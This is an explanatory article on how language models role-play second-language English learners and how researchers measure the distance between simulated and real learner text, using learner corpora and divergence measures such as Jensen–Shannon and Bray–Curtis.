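# How faithfully language models role-play a population of learners, and how the gap from real learners is measured

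## What it means to simulate a group of learners

A simulated learner is a computer program that produces what a person still learning a subject might produce, such as an essay with mistakes in it, an answer to a test question or a turn in a conversation with a teacher. Researchers built the early ones by writing out rules for each kind of mistake, a laborious method that worked best in well-defined subjects such as arithmetic (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the work much easier. With role-play prompting, a researcher can ask a model in ordinary words to answer as a ten-year-old, or as a Japanese student of English, and collect a thousand essays in an afternoon. Researchers can test whether those essays resemble the ones that a thousand real students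 would write, because real students have left a large written record.

People learning English as a second language are the best-documented group of learners, and linguists have spent decades working out why they write as they do.

### How a first language shapes a second

A person's native language is their L1, and a language they learn later is an L2. Habits from the L1 carry over into the L2, which is called transfer. Japanese, for example, has no articles, and Japanese speakers often have trouble with "a" and "the". Matta, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example "I went to library" in *Dango*. Transfer can also help where the two languages work alike.

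Transfer also affects correct sentences. A learner who finds a construction hard may avoid it or rely too heavily on a safer one. Linguists call these avoidance and overuse. Neither produces an error, so an error count misses both.

Bahar, Kunter and Kos (2026), in *Errors, avoidance, and L1 transfer in English relative clauses*, counted errors and avoidance separately. In their study, 45 Sorani Kurdish speakers joined pairs of English sentences in one test and translated into English in another. Every item required a relative clause, half of them subject relatives ("the man who saw the dog") and half object relatives ("the man who the dog saw"). In the joining test, the learners got 14.4% of the subject relatives wrong and left 7.5% blank, compared with 30.8% wrong and 16.9% blank for object relatives. The most common error with object relatives was an extra pronoun, as in "This is the child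 who they found him". Kurdish allows this pronoun only in object relatives, and the learners never added one in a subject relative.

The translation test produced almost the same number of wrong object relatives, 108 against 111, but 83 blanks against 61, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, anyone who looked only at the errors would miss the blanks. A blank on a timed test is a rough stand-in for avoidance, since the learner may have run out of time.

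Avoidance is even harder to establish in free writing, because nobody can see the sentence a learner decided against. The classic case is Jacquelyn Schachter's 1974 article "An error in error analysis", which reported that Chinese and Japanese learners avoided English relative clauses because they found them difficult. Kamimoto, Shimura and Kellerman (1992), in *A second language classic reconsidered*, concluded that the data neither proved nor disproved avoidance. Learners may produce few relative clauses for other reasons. Researchers can directly measure usage frequency, meaning how often a feature appears, and a simulator can get that wrong even when its mistakes look realistic.

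### The record of real learners

A learner corpus is a collection of texts or transcripts by real learners, usually labeled with each learner's first language (L1) and proficiency. For proficiency, most corpora use the six-level scale of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe published in 2001. Basic users (A1 and A2) can manage simple phrases and routine exchanges. Independent users (B1 and B2) can write connected text, on familiar topics at B1 and on more abstract ones at B2. C1 and C2 are the levels for proficient users.

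Studies of simulated Asian learners often use the International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE), developed by Shin'ichiro Ishikawa at Kobe University. According to *Quantitative Reconsideration of an L1 Effect on Asian Learners' L2 English Writing* (Ishikawa, 2025), the main written part contains 4,800 essays by 2,400 college students from ten Asian countries and regions. All the students wrote on the same two topics, part-time jobs for students and a smoking ban in restaurants. They had 20 to 40 minutes to write 200 to 300 words, and could use a spell checker but not a dictionary. Each student is placed in one of four proficiency bands, from A2 to B2 or above, based on scores from standard English tests or a vocabulary test. ICNALE also includes speech. *The ICNALE Edited Essays* (Ishikawa, 2018) lists one-minute monologues alongside the essays, and *Development of ICNALE-Dialogue*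 (Ishikawa, 2020) describes interviews with 425 people, including native speakers.

The EF-Cambridge Open Language Database (EFCAMDAT) is far larger and less uniform. A notice on Beijing Foreign Studies University's website, *Release of the second version of EF-Cambridge Open Language Database* (2019), lists over 83 million words from 174,000 adult learners at levels A1 to C2. The learners wrote the texts as assignments for the online school of EF Education First, a language-teaching company. The texts come with teachers' corrections and scores, according to LINGUIST List's 2013 announcement of the first release, *EF Cambridge Open Language Database*. The University of Cambridge also distributes a cleaned version and a smaller set with coded errors.

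Three other collections have more detailed labels:

- CLC FCE holds scripts by candidates for the First Certificate in English, a Cambridge examination at about level B2. Annotators marked and classified the errors, and the data include each candidate's L1 and marks. Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016), in *FCE-public for error detection*, released a version for training programs that find errors.
- Write and Improve is a website where learners submit essays for automatic feedback and then revise them. Nicholls, Caines and Buttery (2024), in *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024*, published more than 23,000 of these essays, successive drafts included, by 766 users with 22 different L1s. The labels cover CEFR level and grammatical errors.
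- ELLIPSE consists of essays by secondary-school pupils in the United States who are learning English. Raters scored each essay for qualities such as vocabulary, grammar and cohesion, and did not mark individual errors.

The label "B1 learner" means slightly different things in different corpora. ICNALE bases the level on test scores, while EFCAMDAT uses the course levels of the school its texts come from.

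The setting matters as well, perhaps more than the L1. ICNALE uses the same tasks in every country, so Ishikawa could test whether essays by people with the same or related L1s resemble one another. He merged essays by 2,318 students at level B1, including some from eight newly added countries, into 68 sets by region, level and topic. He then clustered the sets by the frequency of 100 common words. One of the two largest clusters contained every set about part-time jobs, and the other contained every set about smoking. When he clustered by 67 grammatical features instead, the division by topic was weaker but still present. L1 had some influence within the smaller clusters, but Ishikawa judged it "less decisive and stable than is usually believed".

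His test was strict. It required all the speakers of related languages, and nobody else, to group together on dozens of features at once, so it could easily miss a strong effect of Japanese on articles alone. But his result does mean that if simulated and real learners wrote about different things, the difference between them may have little to do with learning.

### How a language model comes to play a learner

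A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and suitable replies so that it answers questions. Fine-tuning is any further training on a smaller, chosen body of text.

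Matta and colleagues trained their model, Dango, in three stages. They pretrained it on 100 billion tokens of Japanese web text, after filtering out most of the English. They then tuned it on Japanese instructions, and finally on about 9,000 short English lessons with explanations in Japanese. Dango is a trained simulator because its builders changed its weights to make it behave like a learner. A prompted simulator is an ordinary model, usually one with excellent English, that has only been told to act like a learner.

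The instructions given to the model can be short or detailed. The simplest kind gives only a persona, such as a Japanese learner of English at level B1, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about such people. A fuller prompt also describes the learner's first language and the difficulties it tends to cause. A researcher can also include worked examples for the model to imitate, or give it one learner's past work, such as essays or test answers, and have it produce that person's next piece.

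Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?*, combined several of these for seven Asian L1s. Their prompts set up a conversation between a native speaker and an L2 speaker of intermediate to upper-intermediate ability. The researchers asked for typical mistakes ("He have"), roundabout wording ("thing for fixing paper" in place of "stapler") and fillers such as "How to say...". The prompts also included notes on the L1 and sample dialogues of at least 20 turns in the L1, with English translations. The notes on Malay have ten headings, from particles to politeness. To see what this extra material contributed, the researchers also generated dialogues without valid information about the L1.

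Another setting, the sampling temperature, controls how random the output is. Suppose that after "I went to" a model gives "the" a probability of 90% and "library" 10%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so it never drops the article. At temperature 1, it samples according to the model's probabilities and drops the article one time in ten. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 2, it would drop the article one time in four.

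Raising the temperature can vary the simulated learners, but it makes every unlikely word more likely, including words that no learner would choose. A temperature of 0 is also a problem when simulating a group, because the same prompt should then produce the same learner each time. Gao and colleagues used 0, so the variety in their dialogues had to come from differences between prompts.

### Four senses of fidelity

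People who call a simulated learner realistic may mean any of four things.

The weakest standard for a simulated learner is that a reader finds its text plausible. This is easy to achieve, and it can easily fool the reader. In the sample dialogues that Gao and colleagues print, the simulated speakers of Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay and Urdu all say "how to say" while searching for a word, a filler that the prompt suggested. Each dialogue is believable by itself, but when compared, the speakers look less like people from four language backgrounds.

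Population fidelity means matching how often a group's members use a feature, how often they get it wrong, and how much they differ from one another. Individual fidelity means matching what one particular learner does. The last kind of fidelity is responding to teaching as a learner does, which includes improving at a believable pace, forgetting, and sometimes failing to take in an explanation.

A simulator can match a group's average, or even its full distribution of errors, without matching the individual learners. In an invented class, a hundred Japanese-speaking students each write an essay with twenty places where English requires an article. Fifty of them leave out two articles and fifty leave out ten, so the average is six. One simulator writes a hundred essays with exactly six omissions in each. Every essay sounds like a learner's and the average is correct, but no real student in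 the class leaves out six. A better simulator writes fifty essays with two omissions and fifty with ten, which matches the group. But its essay for Aiko, who really leaves out two, has ten omissions, and its essay for Kenji, who really leaves out ten, has two, so a teacher who planned their lessons from these essays would give extra article practice to Aiko instead of Kenji.

Suppose the researchers fix that too, and both essays come out right. The teacher then spends an hour teaching articles. Afterward, the real Kenji goes from ten omissions to eight, while the simulated Kenji never leaves out an article again.

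Yuan and colleagues similarly distinguish simulating performance at one moment from simulating learning over time, and add a third goal of simulating human aspects such as motivation, anxiety and personality. They warn that two systems can both be called "simulated students" without being comparable. A program that reproduces wrong answers in short mathematics problems needs different tests from one that plays a pupil through weeks of open conversation. Yuan and colleagues also want builders to specify what a simulated learner knows.

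The kind of fidelity that matters depends on what the simulation is for. New teachers need practice, but real classrooms offer few chances for it, and mistakes there affect real pupils. A simulated pupil for teacher training has to react believably to good and bad teaching and sometimes be bored or confused, but it need not copy any actual child. Developers of AI tutors want simulated students to test and train their systems. How these students respond to teaching is critical, because if they improve whatever the tutor does, the developer cannot tell a good tutor from a poor one.

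Trying out exam questions requires less of a simulation. An examiner wants to know how many students in a given population will get a question right and which wrong answers the others will choose, so the simulated group only has to match the real one at a single moment, and conversation hardly matters. Synthetic training data, such as artificial learner essays for teaching a program to correct grammar, need realistic errors. A program trained on mistakes nobody makes will be poorly prepared to correct real ones, such as "I went to library".

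## How to measure the distance between simulated and real learner text

Comparing simulated essays with real ones takes six steps. Researchers match the tasks and the learners, collect both sets of text, label the features or errors, turn the counts into distributions, compute the distance between them, and check how far apart two groups of real learners are by the same measure. The distance formulas are short, and most mistakes happen in the other steps.

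### Matching and collecting the texts

Ideally, the two sets of text differ only in who produced them. Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, came close to this by using a model fine-tuned on learner writing to produce a counterpart to each real essay, on the same topic and at the same score or CEFR level. Matching levels matters because learners make fewer errors as they improve. If most of the simulated group writes at B2 and most of the real group at A2, the simulated group will look too accurate even if every essay is realistic for its level.

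The simulated and real texts also need to match in L1, time limit and permitted aids. Matta and colleagues compared different tasks, since their models translated separate Japanese sentences into English while the Japanese students in ICNALE wrote essays. A student writing an essay can avoid a construction they are unsure of, but a translator has to translate whatever the Japanese sentence contains. The models and the students could therefore differ in how often they use a feature even if their English were equally good.

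Prompted models may also write too much. *SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) had models imitate essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10. The median essay from one prompted model, Qwen2.5-7B, had 304 words, compared with 167 for the pupils. A longer essay contains more errors and repeats more words, so raw counts are misleading. *SWIM* counted errors per 100 words and measured variety of vocabulary within windows of 50 words.

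Researchers should keep every essay the model produces, including the implausible ones, because selecting the best would make the simulator look more realistic than it is. They also need to compare these essays with real ones that were not used to build the simulator. Nguyen compared the generated essays with the real essays used as training material, so the match might be less close for new learners.

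### Labeling and counting

Labels can come from people, rule-based programs or language models. In CLC FCE, people marked 77 types of error by hand. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, flags problems in a text. Another program, ERRANT, compares a text with a corrected version and classifies each change. Gao and colleagues, and later Matta and colleagues, used GPT-4o to find every instance of features such as tense agreement.

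The same labels support several different counts. Suppose a student writes 200 words with 20 places for an article, gets 6 of them wrong, and makes 4 other errors. The error rate for articles is 6/20, or 30%. Articles account for 6 of the 10 errors, so they make up 60% of the error profile. Error density is the number of errors per 100 words:

error density = 100 × errors / words

For this student it is 5. A student who avoids relative clauses makes fewer errors with them, which lowers the error density, but the error rate may be unchanged. Gao and colleagues measured usage frequency but not correctness, and compared groups by a difference in mutual information, so their distances cannot show whether the simulated errors are realistic.

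### Measures of shape and measures of amount

Suppose the researchers have sorted all the errors into types. Let *pᵢ* be the share of the human errors that belong to type *i*, and *qᵢ* the share of the simulated errors. Together these shares form two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*. A standard way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

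The divergence is a sum over all error types. Each term compares a type's two shares as a ratio and weights the result by how common the type is among the human errors. If the profiles are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is large when learners often make an error that the simulator seldom makes, and KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is large in the opposite case. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) use the two directions to separate these faults in machine-written text generally in *MAUVE*. They also point out that the divergence is infinite when the first distribution includes something that the second lacks entirely. For example, if one learner in a thousand makes a word-order error and the simulator never does, KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is infinite, however well the rest matches.

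Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) solves this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, *M*, whose shares are *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

The average includes every type that occurs on either side, so the result is always finite. It is the same in both directions and ranges from 0, for identical profiles, to log 2, for profiles with no error type in common. This maximum is about 0.693 nats with natural logarithms, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms.

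Total variation distance is easier to interpret:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

It is the share of the errors on one side that would have to change type for the two profiles to match.

For an invented example, take four types of error:

| Error type | Human share | Model share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Tense | 20% | 30% | 25% |
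| Agreement | 10% | 30% | 20% |

The divergence of the human profile from the average is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.056. The model's divergence, calculated the same way, is about 0.051. JSD is the mean of the two, about 0.053 nats, or 0.077 bits. The shares differ by 20, 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, so total variation, which is half their sum, is 0.30.

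Now suppose that the model has exactly the human proportions but makes twice as many errors. If the learners make 4, 3, 2 and 1 errors of the four types per 100 words, the model makes 8, 6, 4 and 2. The shares are identical, so JSD and total variation are both zero, although every simulated page has twice as many mistakes as a real one. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity (BCD), which ecologists use to compare counts of species at two sites, does register the difference. It uses the amounts themselves, *xᵢ* and *yᵢ*, instead of shares:

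BCD = Σ |*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*| / Σ (*xᵢ* + *yᵢ*)

In this case it is 10/30, or 1/3.

BCD cannot replace JSD, because it does not distinguish the wrong mix of errors from the wrong number of them. If the first model makes ten errors per 100 words, as the learners do, but in the wrong proportions, its BCD is 6/20, or 0.30. This is almost the same score as that of the other model, which makes too many errors but in the right proportions. A builder needs to know which fault a model has, because the remedies differ. A study should therefore report one measure of error proportions, such as JSD, and one of the number of errors, most simply the error density of both real and simulated learners. Matta and colleagues report both JSD and BCD for error rates, for a similar reason. If a simulator makes no errors, it has no error profile, so JSD is undefined, while BCD takes its maximum value of 1.

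A narrow measure can overstate how closely a model imitates learners. Do and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write like pupils with low scores, and it made 1.15 grammatical errors per 100 words, close to the pupils' 1.04. But it also made 6.31 spelling errors per 100 words to the pupils' 4.22, and 12.57 capitalization errors to their 0.65. If the three counts do not overlap, capitalization accounts for 11% of the pupils' errors and 63% of Claude's.

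Some researchers combine shape and amount in one score. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, compare a simulated essay with the real learner's essay on the same task, using this formula for two error densities *a* and *b*:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

*d* is 1 if the densities are equal and 0 if only one of them is zero. If both are zero, it is defined as 1. Half of an essay's score is *d* for the total error density, which penalizes an essay that is too clean. The other half is the average of *d* over seven types of problem that LanguageTool reports, such as misspelling, grammar and whitespace. This average penalizes an essay that has the right number of errors but the wrong mixture.

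The measures compare as follows on the invented example, which has four types instead of the seven. A higher density match is better.

| Simulated group | JSD (nats) | Total variation | BCD | Density match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount, wrong proportions | 0.053 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Right proportions, twice the amount | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The density match counts an error type that appears in neither essay as a perfect match, so a flawless simulated essay still scores 0.29 against a learner's essay with errors of three of the seven types. The types are also broad. Articles, prepositions, tense and agreement would probably all count as grammar, so the score could hardly show whether a simulated Japanese speaker makes the errors typical of Japanese speakers.

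Yang and colleagues rejected BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures that count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. No learner writes the same essay twice, so even a perfect simulator's essay would share little wording with the real one. A polished essay on the right topic would share some keywords with the real essay, and could score higher than one with the learner's typical mistakes. Pillutla and colleagues also consider such measures unsuitable whenever a task has many acceptable answers.

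### How far apart two groups of real learners are

A JSD of 0.053 is hard to interpret without a human-to-human baseline, such as the JSD between two classes of Japanese students at the same level. Those classes would not have identical profiles either, so no simulator can be expected to score below the baseline.

Part of the baseline comes from chance. Small samples have uneven profiles, and because JSD cannot be negative, this unevenness raises the distance instead of cancelling out. Two samples from the same population, each with *n* errors of *k* types, have an expected JSD of roughly (*k* − 1)/(4*n*) nats. With four types and 20 errors on each side, about what two essays might contain, the expected JSD is 0.038, so the 0.053 in the example would be unremarkable. With 1,000 errors on each side, chance would produce less than 0.001, and 0.053 would be strong evidence of a difference.

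The approximation treats errors as independent, but a learner who drops one article will probably drop more, so ten errors by one person are weaker evidence about a group than ten errors by ten people. The same objection applies to Yang and colleagues' argument that their sample is large enough. They have 26 test essays per learner and argue that their estimate rests on the hundred to a thousand errors in those essays, not on the number of essays. That is partly true, but errors in one essay share a topic and the writer's mood that day, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of errors.

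A safer way to find the baseline is to split the real learners at random into two halves, keeping each person's work together, and compute the distance between the halves. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the distance varies. The researchers then compare a simulated group with one real half of the same size. If the result lies within the range for two real halves, that measure cannot distinguish the simulated learners from real ones. The sizes must be equal because the upward bias shrinks as a sample grows, so a larger simulated sample would look closer than it is.

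A second comparison, between learners with different L1s, shows whether a measure can detect transfer. Gao and colleagues plotted how people with different L1s used certain features, with native English speakers alongside. For tense agreement, the curves were fairly similar for all the L1s. A simulator could therefore match Japanese speakers closely on such a feature even if its English had no specifically Japanese traits. The result would be persuasive if the simulated Japanese speakers were about as close to real ones as two groups of real Japanese speakers are to each other, and clearly farther from Korean or Thai speakers.

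Baselines of this kind are easy to compute from any learner corpus, but Matta and colleagues' tables contain only distances between models and people. Their lowest JSD for error rates against Japanese essays, 0.011, might be as low as the distance between two sets of human essays, or several times higher. The density match also lacks a human baseline. If a learner made 6 errors per 100 words in one essay and 12 in the next, the two essays would score only 0.5 against each other on total density.

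### Comparisons that need no error labels

Labeling texts by hand is slow, and automatic labeling is unreliable. Another approach is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell real texts from simulated ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) argues for using classifiers to test whether two samples come from the same source, including when one comes from a generative model. To apply this test to learner text, researchers mix equal numbers of real and simulated essays, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. The classifier will be right about 50% of the time if the two sets are indistinguishable, so reliably higher accuracy shows that they differ.

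How far the classifier's accuracy must exceed chance depends on the size of the test set. With 100 test essays, guessing gives a standard deviation of five percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% is only weak evidence of a difference. With 10,000, even 52% is convincing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this dependence as a weakness of the method. Essays used for training can't be used for testing, so the method works poorly on small data sets and can easily miss a real difference. Many learner groups are small once researchers have matched L1, level and topic.

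With equal numbers of real and simulated samples, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. In the invented example, someone who saw only the type of a single error could guess its source correctly at most 65% of the time. An essay contains many errors, and each one adds evidence, so accuracy rises with text length even if the simulator stays the same. Accuracy on essays is therefore not comparable with accuracy on single sentences.

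Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, applied the method to social media. They had nine open-weight models, most of them small, imitate individual users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. They then trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, to separate the models' replies from real ones. Its accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. After the researchers tried various ways to improve the imitations, it was still 70% to 80%.

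A classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting differences in grammar, or in something as trivial as length or punctuation, so accuracy alone doesn't identify what is wrong with the simulated text. Pagan and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on named features, such as word length, hashtags and sentiment, and looked at which ones it relied on. A score for toxic language was among the most useful features on all three platforms.

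Low classifier accuracy can also be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the models whose replies BERT detected less accurately, yet their replies differed from real ones in more categories of topic and emotion than most other models' replies. When the researchers generated 20 replies at a time and kept the one a classifier rated most human, the replies became less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. A learner simulator could likewise produce text that passes as human but differs from what learners write.

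Native-language identification is a narrower test. Researchers train a classifier on real essays to predict the writer's L1, then run it on the simulated ones. If it attributes essays by simulated Japanese speakers to Japanese speakers, those essays contain some of the traces that real Japanese speakers leave. The classifier's accuracy on simulated essays should match its accuracy on real essays it was not trained on, rather than reach 100%. If it identifies 80% of real Japanese speakers but 99% of simulated ones, the simulation exaggerates those traces. The classifier can also rely on content, since an essay that mentions Tokyo is easy to place without any evidence from grammar.

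MAUVE, the measure by Pillutla and colleagues, compares whole collections of text. A language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A clustering program groups the embeddings from both collections, and the researchers count how many human and machine texts are in each cluster. These counts give two distributions, like the shares of error types. The researchers then mix the two distributions in every possible proportion and compute the KL divergence of each distribution from each mixture. When the mixture has equal parts, the average of the two divergences is JSD. The results for all the mixtures form a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. A value of 1 means the two distributions are the same, and lower values mean they are farther apart.

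The curve reflects both text that no human would write and human text that the model fails to produce. The second fault matters for simulated learners, who may each be plausible but too much alike. Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on continuations of web pages, news articles and stories, but not on learner writing. It agreed with human judgments better than earlier measures did. An embedding may change a great deal with the topic of an essay and very little when the writer leaves out an article such as "the", so MAUVE could easily rate error-free essays on the right topic as close to the real ones.

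Test answers, unlike essays, come with their own yardstick, since researchers can compare which questions real and simulated students find difficult.

### What can distort the numbers

The JSD reported for the same two profiles depends on the base of the logarithm and on whether the study takes the square root. In the invented example, JSD is 0.053 in nats (natural logarithm) and 0.077 in bits (base 2). Some researchers use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.231 or 0.277. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function that returns the square root. A reader who doesn't know which version a study used could be wrong by a factor of five. Matta and colleagues and Nguyen both give formulas for the divergence itself, but neither formula specifies the base of the logarithm.

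The choice of error categories can hide a difference between the two sets of texts. Suppose the coders in the example had used only two types, one for articles and agreement and the other for prepositions and tense. Both the learners' errors and the model's would then divide 50/50, and JSD would fall from 0.053 to zero, although the texts had not changed. Finer categories never hide a difference that coarser ones show, but they leave fewer errors in each category, which increases the divergence due to chance. With 1,000 errors on each side, chance alone produces a JSD of about 0.0015 with seven types and about 0.02 with 77. Nguyen found the highest divergences mostly at the extremes of the proficiency scale, where there were few essays, and merged the scores with the fewest essays in CLC FCE to reduce the problem.

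Mistakes in labeling are harder to see. In Gao and colleagues' study, three doctoral students checked 15% of the annotated dialogues and judged 84.1% of GPT-4o's labels to be correct. One error was labeling "a little bit trouble" as a collocation. The researchers improved the instructions after this check. But checking only the labels GPT-4o assigned does not show how many features it missed, and a single accuracy figure does not show whether it labels human and simulated text equally well.

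If a labeler confuses tense errors with agreement errors equally often in simulated and real text, it blurs the two error profiles and makes the simulator look better than it is. If it makes more mistakes on one of them, the measured distance may be too large or too small. In the studies by Gao and colleagues and by Matta and colleagues, the labeler, GPT-4o, was also one of the models under test. It might miss its own errors, or it might find them more easily because they are textbook cases. Matta and colleagues also had it label the models' translations one sentence at a time but the students' essays in groups of five sentences, which make it easier to judge a pronoun that refers back to an earlier sentence.

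Nguyen had a similar problem with ELLIPSE, where one program corrected the essays and ERRANT classified the corrections. Missing punctuation made up 14% of the errors in the real essays and 31% in the generated ones, by far the largest mismatch in the study. Nguyen could not determine whether the automatic labels, the corpus or the generator caused the mismatch.

A simulator can also improve its score by adapting to the quirks of the measure used to evaluate it. Do and colleagues used an automatic essay scorer both to train some of their models and to evaluate them. To check for this problem, they graded the essays again with two scorers not used in the training, one with a different design and one trained on different essays. Most or all of the improvement remained with both scorers. Few other studies of simulated learners include such a check, which would be just as useful when a researcher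 rewrites a prompt until the JSD goes down.

The measured distance depends on the human sample as well as the simulator. Matta and colleagues compared GPT-4o's translations with Japanese learners' essays from ICNALE, and then with Japanese learners' interviews from the same corpus. GPT-4o's JSD for error rates was 0.037 against the essays and 0.010 against the interviews, which moved it from fourth place among six models to first. Changing the topic could have a comparable effect, since topic strongly shaped Ishikawa's clusters.

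Averages can hide a lack of variety. In the invented class, students left out either two articles or ten, while the simulator always left out six. If researchers pool all the errors before computing JSD, the result is zero, a perfect match. If they sort the essays into those with few, some and many omissions, the real and simulated classes have no group in common, and JSD takes its maximum of 0.693 nats. Comparing the spread from essay to essay is therefore as important as comparing totals. Do and colleagues compared the spread of essay scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pupils averaged 0.58 and the prompted Qwen model 0.74, but it is more revealing that a quarter of the model's essays received the highest possible score.

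For these reasons, comparing JSD values from different studies doesn't show which simulator is better. Dango's score for error rates was 0.011 and most of Nguyen's values for CLC FCE were below 0.10, but the two studies calculated their distributions differently. Nguyen divided the number of errors of each of 77 types by the total number of errors, separately for each essay score. For Dango, Matta and colleagues took the error rates for seven features and rescaled them to add up to one, which gives a rare feature as much weight as a common one. Suppose a learner gets 10% of 100 articles wrong and 10% of 10 modal verbs. Articles account for 91% of these errors by Nguyen's method, but 50% by Matta and colleagues' method.

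Comparisons within one study are safer, because the texts, labels and formula are usually the same for every simulator. Across studies, the most informative figure would be each simulator's distance divided by the human-to-human baseline for the same corpus, categories and sample size. Even that ratio depends on the categories, since crude ones make simulators and real learners look alike. The only full solution is to run all the simulators on the same tasks and have the same labeler label their output and the real essays together, without knowing which is which.

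## Role-played second-language English compared with learner corpora

Gao and colleagues had language models play second-language English speakers in conversation and compared the results with interviews from ICNALE, a corpus of Asian learners' English. They counted how often certain features of English occurred, but not how often the speakers got them wrong. Matta and colleagues later measured error rates too, but they adapted the first study's prompts and labeling method, so a weakness in either could affect both studies.

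### The simulated conversations

The ICNALE interviews contain 4,250 dialogues with 425 people, about 1.6 million tokens. Gao and colleagues chose speakers of seven first languages from this collection: Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Urdu. They generated 2,600 dialogues at temperature 0 with five models from 2024, which were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. An even split over the five models, the seven first languages and native English would give only 65 dialogues for each combination of model and language.

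GPT-4o labeled eight features in the human and the generated dialogues:

| Feature | What counts as an instance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | A determiner or adjective with a noun that must match it | "100 cars" |
| Tense agreement | A verb whose tense must fit a time expression | "I did a task yesterday" |
| Subject–verb agreement | A verb that must match its subject | "She is amazing" |
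| Modal verbs and expressions | Words for likelihood, ability, permission or duty | "She might come" |
| Quantifiers and numerals | Words for amounts | "some", "a few" |
| Noun–verb collocations | A verb and noun that usually go together | "drive a car" |
| Reference words | Words that refer to something mentioned elsewhere | "she", "him" |
| Speech acts | Assertions, questions, requests and commands | "Could you open the window?" |

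Human checkers accepted 84.1% of a sample of these labels. GPT-4o also had to record whether each instance was correct. Because Gao and colleagues were interested in avoidance, they left the analysis of correctness to future work, so "He have a car" counts the same as "He has a car".

The main condition used the full L1 prompt, which includes notes and sample conversations. The notes describe the L1, not the mistakes its speakers make in English. For example, the Malay notes say that "pun" adds emphasis and that "nak" is an informal way to mark the future. The model has to infer how such habits would affect a Malay speaker's English. A sample interview with Mei, from Hong Kong, gives more direct guidance. Talking about her marketing job, Mei says "write article" and "need many idea", and uses "how to say" when searching for words.

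For the baseline, the researchers gave the model no valid information about an L1. The one example they print is a chat between two native speakers, Mike and Sarah, and their graphs label the baseline "English-Generated", so it appears to be ordinary native English. If so, an improvement over it shows only that a model playing a Japanese learner sounds more like Japanese learners than a model playing a native speaker does. To show that the notes on Japanese helped, the researchers would have needed a third set of dialogues in which the model played a learner with no particular L1.

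### What the distance means

Gao and colleagues define their distance in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent. Let *Y* be how often a feature occurs in someone's English, *D* the English that the person has heard, and *X* the person's knowledge of the L1. *X′* is whatever takes the place of that knowledge in the model. The definition starts from how much better *X* predicts *Y* than *X′* does, averaged over many cases (E stands for the average):

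*d* = E[log *p*(*Y* | *D*, *X*) − log *p*(*Y* | *D*, *X′*)]

Dividing both probabilities by *p*(*Y* | *D*), the probability for someone whose L1 is unknown, leaves the difference unchanged:

*d* = E[log (*p*(*Y* | *D*, *X*) / *p*(*Y* | *D*))] − E[log (*p*(*Y* | *D*, *X′*) / *p*(*Y* | *D*))]

The first average is the mutual information between real learners' L1 knowledge and their English. The researchers treat the second as the same quantity for the model, which gives

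*d* = *I*(*X*; *Y* | *D*) − *I*(*X′*; *Y* | *D*)

This last step changes what *d* measures. If both averages run over the speech of real learners, *d* is a KL divergence, which is zero only when the model's distribution matches theirs. But the second average is a mutual information only if it runs over the model's own speech. In that case, *d* compares how strongly the L1 affects the English of real and role-played learners, and the effect can be equally strong in both even if their English is quite different.

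Suppose half the speakers are Japanese and half are Thai. Real Japanese speakers use some feature in 80% of their conversations, and real Thai speakers use it in 20%. A simulator reverses these rates. In both the real and simulated data, knowing a speaker's L1 gives 0.278 bits of information about whether the feature will occur. The difference between the two values is zero, a perfect score, although the simulator is wrong about both groups. The KL divergence between real and simulated speakers is 1.2 bits for each language.

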